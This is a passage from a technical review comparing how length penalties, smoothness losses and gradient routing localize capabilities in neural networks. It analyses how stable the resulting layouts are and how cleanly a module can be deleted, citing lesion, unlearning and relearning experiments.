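Gradient descent can also adjust the units' positions. On a plane, two units can then trade places by moving around each other while their weights stay the same. If distance affects only the penalty, the network's outputs don't change during the swap, so the barrier between A and B disappears.

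A length penalty alone can make all the units end up in the same place. With fixed weights, halving every coordinate halves the sideways length of every connection, so the penalty keeps pulling the units together until the network has no spatial structure.

Wołczyk, Śmieja and colleagues (2019), in *Biologically-Inspired Spatial Neural Networks*, prevent this with a repulsion term. They start the units at random points on a plane and add two terms to the task loss for each layer they want to organize. One is a length penalty on the layer's incoming connections, divided by the number of units $N$. The other is

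$$V = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j} e^{-\lVert p_i - p_j \rVert}$$

where $p_i$ is the position of unit $i$. A pair of units adds most to this sum when both are at the same point. At a distance of 1 the pair's contribution falls to 37 percent of that maximum, and at a distance of 3 to 5 percent. The repulsion therefore mainly keeps nearby units apart.

Wołczyk and colleagues trained networks to classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing at the same time. The units separated into two main clusters, one for each task, with some outliers. For the activations, they used a sigmoid, an S-shaped function, instead of the common ReLU function, which replaces negative sums with zero. With ReLU, a network could reduce the length penalty by rescaling its weights, without moving any units. Their preliminary experiments seemed to confirm that this happens.

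In *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning*, distance is useful as well as costly, because it sets the delay of each signal. Let $G_{ij}$ be the rate at which the task loss rises as the delay from unit $i$ to unit $j$ grows. The slope of the task loss for the unit's horizontal position $x_i$ is then

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{task loss}}{\partial x_i} = \sum_j \frac{x_i - x_j}{d_{ij}}\,(G_{ij} + G_{ji})$$

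Training pulls two units together if a longer delay between them would raise the loss, and pushes them apart if a longer delay would lower it. Each unit moves according to the sum of these pulls and pushes.

A layer of 128 units has 16,384 possible delays but only 256 coordinates, so moving a unit to change one delay also changes others. The networks were still about as accurate as networks that learned every delay separately. In this design, however, moving a unit changes the timing of its signals, so two units can no longer swap positions without affecting the outputs.

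The study has no repulsion term, and its length penalty does not move the units. They stay apart because long delays are useful. The networks spread out during training. If distance were only a disadvantage, the researchers expect that nearly all the units would drift to the centre. The networks spread further as the penalty on weights grew stronger, but became small again at the highest strength. The researchers suggest that a network with fewer usable connections has to rely more on long delays, until lengthening some delays harms the others too much.

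### How stable the layouts are

In an ordinary network, it doesn't matter which of the equivalent orderings a random seed leads to. With a spatial loss, two runs can end in layouts of different quality, or in equally good layouts that look different.

BIMT is very sensitive to its starting weights. Adding noise of about one millionth to them changed the final network for addition with remainder. Liu and colleagues think that training passes through many branching points, where a tiny difference can lead to another solution. The swaps may add to this sensitivity, since a small change in the weights can determine which of two similar swaps BIMT makes. Many runs still shared some features, such as a small pattern, repeated many times, in which three units in the first hidden layer connected to a single unit in the second.

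TDANN's maps had similar overall properties in all five runs. For example, the smoothness score for preferred stripe width ranged from 0.38 to 0.54. But these scores do not depend on where a particular patch lies. Margalit and colleagues measured how much patches for different categories overlapped, but did not quantify other aspects of their arrangement, such as which side of the place patches the face patches were on.

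Fixed inputs can make locations more repeatable, as they did for the face and scene clusters in Blauch and colleagues' 2025 model. The penalty on connections from an earlier visual area differed between the two ends of the sheet, so a layout and its mirror image were no longer equivalent.

When positions are free to move, individual coordinates mean even less, because shifting or rotating the whole layout leaves the distances between units unchanged. The relation between a unit's position and its role can still be stable. In *Space as Time*, for example, the link between positions and input weights held across 20 random starts. Wołczyk and colleagues ran each experiment three times, but they report how much accuracy varied, not how much the layouts did.

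A direct test of stability would have to ignore rotations and mirror images. Researchers could train two networks from different seeds, match their units by activation as Ainsworth and colleagues do, and check whether pairs of units that are close in one network are also close in the other. Running this test with each loss would show how much of a layout is due to the task and how much is due to chance.

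## Which loss makes a module easier to remove

Excision means deleting a group of units to remove one capability while leaving the others intact. A length penalty can divide a network into parts that look easy to separate, and a smoothness loss can gather the units for faces or verbs into a patch that looks just as easy to remove. Few researchers have tried removing either kind of module, and nobody seems to have compared the two under the same conditions.

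### What a clean cut requires

For an excision to be clean, the network must lose the target capability, keep its other capabilities, and not regain the lost one after brief retraining.

The third condition is there because a network can score badly on a task right after a deletion and still have the internal mechanisms for it. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) distinguishes such a network from one that lacks those mechanisms. The two may have the same score at first, but a little retraining on the task tells them apart. The paper cites earlier work in which language models pruned to remove a concept relearned it very quickly.

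Suppose the output depends on ten units that signal whether a picture shows a face. An eleventh unit elsewhere carries the same signal, but its outgoing weight is close to zero. Deleting the ten units removes the capability, but training can restore it by strengthening a single connection. A smoothness loss makes such near-copies more likely because it creates redundancy among neighbours. If the copies all lie inside the patch, though, deleting the patch removes them all.

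### How much damage a cut can do

The second condition has a simple mathematical bound. Each unit outside the deleted group receives a weighted sum of activations, and the deletion removes the group's contribution to that sum. For an outside unit $i$ and a deleted group $G$, the change is at most

$$|\Delta z_i| \le \sum_{k \in G} |w_{ik}|\,|a_k|$$

Here $w_{ik}$ is the weight of the connection from unit $k$ to unit $i$, and $a_k$ is the activation of unit $k$. To estimate the damage to other capabilities, we use the activations on inputs that the network should still handle after the cut. For a group of ten units, the bound works out as follows:

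| Size of each outgoing weight | Activation of each unit on other inputs | Largest possible change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The first cut does little damage because the connections are weak, and the second does little because the group is nearly silent on other inputs. In the third case neither is true, and the change may be large enough to switch outside units on or off.

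This bound is a worst case. If five of the ten weights are positive and five are negative, and the activations are equal, the contributions cancel and the deletion changes nothing. The bound also covers only the direct effect on one unit, which later layers can enlarge or shrink.

The bound depends on the size of the activations as well as the weights, so weak connections alone don't make it small. Removing ten units with activations of 20, each connected to an outside unit by a weight of 0.01, can still change that unit's input by 2.

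A group can also be active on other inputs and still be removed without affecting them. If the ten units in the third row always have an activation of 0.5 on those inputs, and all the weights are positive, they always add 1.0 to the outside unit's input. Adding 1.0 to that unit's constant when the group is deleted makes up for the loss exactly on those inputs. With this correction, $a_k$ in the bound becomes the distance between a deleted unit's activation and its average on the other inputs. If the activations stay between 0.45 and 0.55, the largest possible change falls from 1.1 to about 0.1.

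A length penalty acts on the weights in this bound. It weakens connections between a group and distant units, so removing the group should do little damage to those units. But short connections add little to the penalty, so units just outside the group may still depend heavily on the group. The penalty also leaves long connections in place where the task requires them.

A smoothness loss does not guarantee that a patch has weak outgoing connections or that its units are inactive on unrelated pictures. For example, suppose a network has two patches of ten units each. In the first patch, all ten activations rise and fall together between 0 and 1, whatever the picture shows. In the second, they do so only for faces and otherwise stay at 0. Every pair of units within a patch has a correlation of 1, so the smoothness loss does not favour either patch. But if each unit connects to the same outside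 unit with a weight of 0.2, deleting the first patch can change that unit's input by up to 2.0 on a picture of a house, while deleting the second does not change it.

The common signal that Truong and Hasson found in their networks resembles the first patch, because it raised the activity of the whole layer on some images. A smoothness loss can also produce patches like the second one, but only if having units that respond to only one category improves performance on the task.

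### Cutting modules made by a length penalty

The BIMT network trained on two unrelated formulas split into two separate parts, so deleting one part should remove its formula and leave the other nearly unchanged.

Removing a single output is harder in the network that computes $x_1^2$, $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ and $x_1^2 + x_2^2 + x_3^2$, because all three outputs use the same unit for $x_1^2$. Deleting that unit to remove the first output would also spoil the other two. A length penalty encourages such sharing, so it can make a network simpler to read but some of its capabilities harder to remove separately.

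Liu and colleagues tested the effect of deleting each of the three branches, A, B and C, of their tree-shaped network for modular addition. In A and B, the representations of the 59 numbers lie on circles, and in C they form a three-dimensional bow tie. The full network was always right. Deleting A reduced accuracy to 15.25 percent, deleting B to 29.33 percent and deleting C to 33.67 percent.

So the three branches all support the same capability, and each contributes something the others lack. The remaining pairs still did far better than guessing, which would be right about 1.7 percent of the time.

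Liu and colleagues compare the branches to voters in a majority vote that corrects errors. But if each of three voters were usually right, the other two could manage without the third. The results fit better with branches that each narrow down the answer. Suppose there are four possible answers, and the correct one is W:

| Branch | Answers it supports |
|---|---|
| A | W, X, Y |
| B | W, X, Z |
| C | W, Y, Z |

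With all three branches, W has three votes and every other answer has two. If we delete any one branch, W ties with another answer. The actual branches give graded scores to 59 answers, but the principle may be the same.

Applying the damage bound to the connections between the branches would not have predicted this result, because the damage occurs where the branches meet at the output. A diagram that shows three separate groups of units does not establish that the groups function separately.

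ITN, the vision model with a length penalty and limits on the signs of its connections, has more natural capabilities to test: recognizing faces, objects and scenes. Its designers disabled circular areas of the third sheet, each centred on the region that responded most strongly to one of these domains, and measured how well the network still recognized each domain.

Disabling 20 percent of the units around a domain's centre harmed performance in that domain the most, but also significantly harmed performance in the other two. This intervention partly met the first condition and failed the second.

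The designers suspected that the circles might explain the damage to other domains, since a circle drawn over an irregular cluster misses some of its units and includes units outside it. They therefore ranked all the units by how strongly they preferred a domain and disabled the highest-ranked ones, wherever they were. The results were similar. At 20 percent, the damage to the other domains was smaller than with the circles but still significant, and the designers conclude that the shape of the clusters explains only some of the damage.

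Shape may matter even less than this suggests. Disabling units by rank also did less damage to the target domain, so part of the difference could come from a weaker lesion. Comparing the two methods at equal damage to the target would show which is more selective.

The bound may explain why even the ranked lesions hurt performance in other domains. A unit that responds most to faces may still respond somewhat to objects, and the final layer can use that response. The length penalty covers connections within and between the three areas, but it does not seem to cover those from the third area to the category units. If so, the network could use face units to recognize clocks without increasing the penalty.

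Neither the BIMT test nor the ITN test included retraining, so we do not know how quickly the lost abilities would have come back.

### Cutting patches made by a smoothness loss

Most tests on networks with a smoothness loss come from neuroscience. Researchers wanted to know whether disabling part of a model has the same effect as disabling part of a brain, which is a different question from whether a module can be removed without harming the model's other abilities.

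Rajalingham, Lee and DiCarlo (2018), in *Selective behavioral deficits from focal inactivation of primate inferior temporal (IT) cortex*, used muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, to silence 25 sites in monkeys' IT cortex, each a few millimetres wide, while the monkeys told pairs of objects apart, such as a dog and a bear. Each injection impaired performance on some pairs much more than on others. On a scale from 0, where all pairs are impaired equally, to 1, where only one pair is impaired, the injections averaged 0.71.

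They then zeroed groups of adjacent units in ten early TDANNs, varying the size of the groups and choosing many locations at random. The models reproduced the relation between the size of the deficits and how selective they were, but only "slightly better" than networks with a shuffled layout. They did not target patches for a particular category, so the results give little evidence of how cleanly one could remove a face patch. The monkeys' results were also well short of 1, so a cut in a real brain is not perfectly clean either.

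Schrimpf, McGrath and colleagues (2024) later found a larger advantage for the trained layout. In *Topographic Deep ANN Models Predict the Perceptual Effects*, they simulated three ways of disturbing a small piece of cortex: muscimol, suppression with light and electrical stimulation. They based each simulation on how the method changes the activity of neurons, and did not tune it to match behaviour. The TDANN reproduced the main qualitative result of all five primate experiments they tried, compared with only one when the model had a random layout.

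A drug injected into the brain spreads from the needle's tip, so it mostly silences neurons that are close together. The effect is selective if those neurons do similar work, but not if they are a random mixture. In an artificial network, a programmer can delete any units, however scattered, so placing similar units together does not by itself make a capability easier to remove.

Judged by the first two conditions, AlKhamissi and colleagues came closest to removing a category from a network with a spatial loss. They suppressed the top 10 percent of the face-selective units in TOPO-OMNI's vision part. The model's ability to identify faces fell almost to zero, while its accuracy on bodies, scenes and objects stayed largely the same. Suppressing the units for bodies, scenes or objects reduced face identification only modestly.

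However, AlKhamissi and colleagues lowered the units' activations instead of deleting the units. They subtracted each unit's average activation on everything else from its average on faces, then lowered its activation in proportion to this difference. Suppose a unit averages 0.8 on faces and 0.2 on other pictures. Subtracting the full difference of 0.6 lowers its typical response to 0.2 for faces and −0.4 for other pictures. The unit still responds more strongly to faces by 0.6, whereas deletion would have set both responses to 0.

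The subtraction is the same for every picture, so it has the same effect as changing the units' constants, and retraining could undo it by changing them back. The experiment therefore shows that these units influence how the model identifies faces, but the subtraction does not remove what the model has learned about faces. AlKhamissi and colleagues do not report a retraining test.

AlKhamissi and colleagues also trained a version of the model without the smoothness loss. It had about as many face-selective units, with about the same selectivity, but the units were scattered across the sheet. They acknowledge that researchers can find and disable such units in a model without a map. They do not seem to have tried the same suppression on the scattered units, so we cannot tell whether the smoothness loss made its effect any cleaner.

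The other models offer less evidence. *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation* (2023) tested lesions in All-TNN, the model without shared filters. Disabling units in low-entropy parts of the sheet left the network with 90.91 percent of its normal accuracy, while disabling units in high-entropy parts left 57.87 percent. This test measured which parts of the visual field matter most for recognition, not whether lesions could remove a category.

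Margalit and colleagues simulated electrical stimulation in TDANN to compare devices of different precision, but stimulation adds activity rather than removing units. Rathi and colleagues do not report disabling TopoLM's verb and noun clusters. They point out that a simulated current could not spread from one layer's sheet to the next. This limits TopoLM as a model of brain stimulation, but researchers could still delete the verb clusters in all 24 sheets. Nobody seems to have published a test of removing a patch from a TopoNet either.

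### Reserving units for a capability in advance

With both spatial losses, training determines which units do what, and researchers then have to find the group to delete. In gradient routing, the designer instead chooses some units before training and steers what the network learns from certain data into them.

Gradient descent normally uses every example to adjust every weight. Cloud and colleagues reduce or stop the updates outside a chosen region when the network processes an example of the capability they may want to remove, so most of the learning from that example happens inside the region. Their method doesn't require giving neurons positions or changing the loss.

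They tried it on a small language model trained on simple children's stories. They targeted stories that mentioned a forest, tree or woodland, about a fifth of the total. They added extra units to some layers, routed learning from selected words in these stories to the extra units, and deleted those units after training. A few more training steps on the other stories repaired some of the damage.

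Cloud and colleagues tested the third condition by retraining the model on 64 of the target stories and recording the best performance it regained. When they had labelled only some of the target stories, gradient routing worked better than leaving the labelled stories out of training, both before and after this retraining. However, gradient routing also worsened performance on the remaining stories, especially when they routed more of the data.

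They attribute this result to what they call absorption. Once the reserved units have learned something useful about forests, they also help to predict unlabelled forest stories. This reduces the errors on those stories, so training pushes the rest of the network less to learn the same thing. When every target story had a label, leaving those stories out of training was the most robust method.

A test on a larger model, with 700 million parameters, shows how much damage the deletion itself can do. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words and word pieces related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 units in each of eight layers. These are the model's losses on biology texts from a test of hazardous knowledge and on ordinary web text:

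| Text | Before deletion | Right after deletion | After repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 2.596 | 4.283 | 2.778 |
| Ordinary | 2.925 | 4.864 | 2.957 |

The deletion harmed the model's performance on ordinary text slightly more than on biology. The effect became selective only after 32 steps of repair on ordinary text. After Cloud and colleagues then retrained the model on two biology examples, its loss on biology was still 0.182 above the original, compared with 0.032 for ordinary text.

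The damage bound helps explain the initial harm. Routing controls which weights each example updates, but all units remain active on every input, so the rest of the network can come to depend on the reserved units.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) switch off the reserved units when the network trains on examples confidently labelled as safe, so the other units have to learn to handle those examples alone. In the bound, this sets $a_k$ to zero on the inputs that the network should still handle, which neither spatial loss does.

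They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. To measure how much had really gone, they retrained it on biology until it was as good as a model that had never lost this knowledge:

| Method | Biology text needed to relearn |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a finished model to forget (RMU) | 13 million tokens |
| Leaving biology articles out of training | 85 million tokens |
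| Also leaving out medicine, chemistry and earth science | 92 million tokens |
| Reserved units, deleted after training | 92 million tokens |

By this measure, deleting the reserved units was about as thorough as never teaching the model biology. The method needed about 6 percent more computation to reach the same performance on other subjects. In smaller models, with 8 to 64 million parameters, less of the unwanted knowledge leaked into the other units as model size increased.

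*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the same idea to models that learn from rewards. It adds two small sets of weights to a model, one to keep and one to discard. When the researchers detect an unintended behaviour, they block the update to the weights they will keep and double the update to the weights they will discard, so the model still learns at about the same overall rate.

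One disadvantage of gradient routing compared with the spatial losses is that someone has to know before training which capability they may want to remove, and has to label at least some examples of it. A length penalty doesn't require this knowledge or these labels, and it may reveal a division that nobody expected.

No method can fully separate capabilities that depend on the same knowledge. Cloud and colleagues note that much of what someone needs to know to build a biological weapon is ordinary biology. Removing one such capability may unavoidably weaken another, as in the BIMT network whose outputs share the unit for $x_1^2$.

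Designers could also combine the methods. They might reserve a region at the edge of a sheet, route the unwanted data there, and use a length penalty to weaken the region's connections to the rest of the sheet. It is unclear whether anyone has tried this.

### A matched test of the two losses

The four networks and the controls proposed earlier for comparing modularity would also work for comparing excision. A fifth network, trained with gradient routing, would show how easy a module can be to remove when the designer chooses its units in advance.

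The task should include some pairs of capabilities that have little in common, such as recognizing faces and written words, and some that overlap, such as recognizing dogs and wolves. A method that works only on pairs with little in common would be of limited use for removing dangerous knowledge from a language model.

For each capability, researchers could rank all the units by how much the capability depends on them, using images kept out of the final test, and delete the highest-ranked ones. Or they could delete a connected region of the sheet. If a smoothness loss makes the capability easier to remove only when they delete connected regions, its benefit is mainly convenience. If it also helps when they delete ranked units, it has changed how the network distributes capabilities across its units.

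To compare the networks fairly, researchers should delete units from each one until the target capability falls to the level of guessing, then measure the damage to the other capabilities. Deleting the same share of units from each network would be unfair, because one may spread a capability over more units than another. Researchers should also adjust the biases of the remaining units in every network to make up for the deleted units' average activity, so that losing this average isn't counted as damage. Deleting random groups of the same size would show how much damage comes from removing that many units, regardless of which ones they are.

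Measuring both factors in the bound would help explain the results. If the length penalty works as expected, the deleted units should have weak connections to the units that other capabilities use. If deleting a patch from a network trained with a smoothness loss does little damage to other capabilities, the more likely reason is that the patch is mostly inactive on other inputs.

For relearning, the researchers could fill the empty places with new, random units, so that every network has the same capacity, and retrain it on the target task. The natural comparison is with a network that never saw the target in training:

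$$\text{relearning ratio} = \frac{\text{examples needed after excision}}{\text{examples needed by a network that never learned the target}}$$

A ratio near 1 means that the deletion left little behind. In Shilov and colleagues' experiment, the ratio is 1.0 for the reserved units and 0.14 for RMU if we use the model with the strictest selection of articles as the comparison.

The length penalty seems more likely to limit damage to other capabilities, at least when the target has its own inputs and outputs. The relearning ratio is harder to predict. A length penalty discourages spare copies, which should leave less to relearn from, but it also encourages sharing, and shared features remain after the deletion. A smoothness loss creates more copies, so its ratio may depend mostly on whether they all lie inside the deleted patch.
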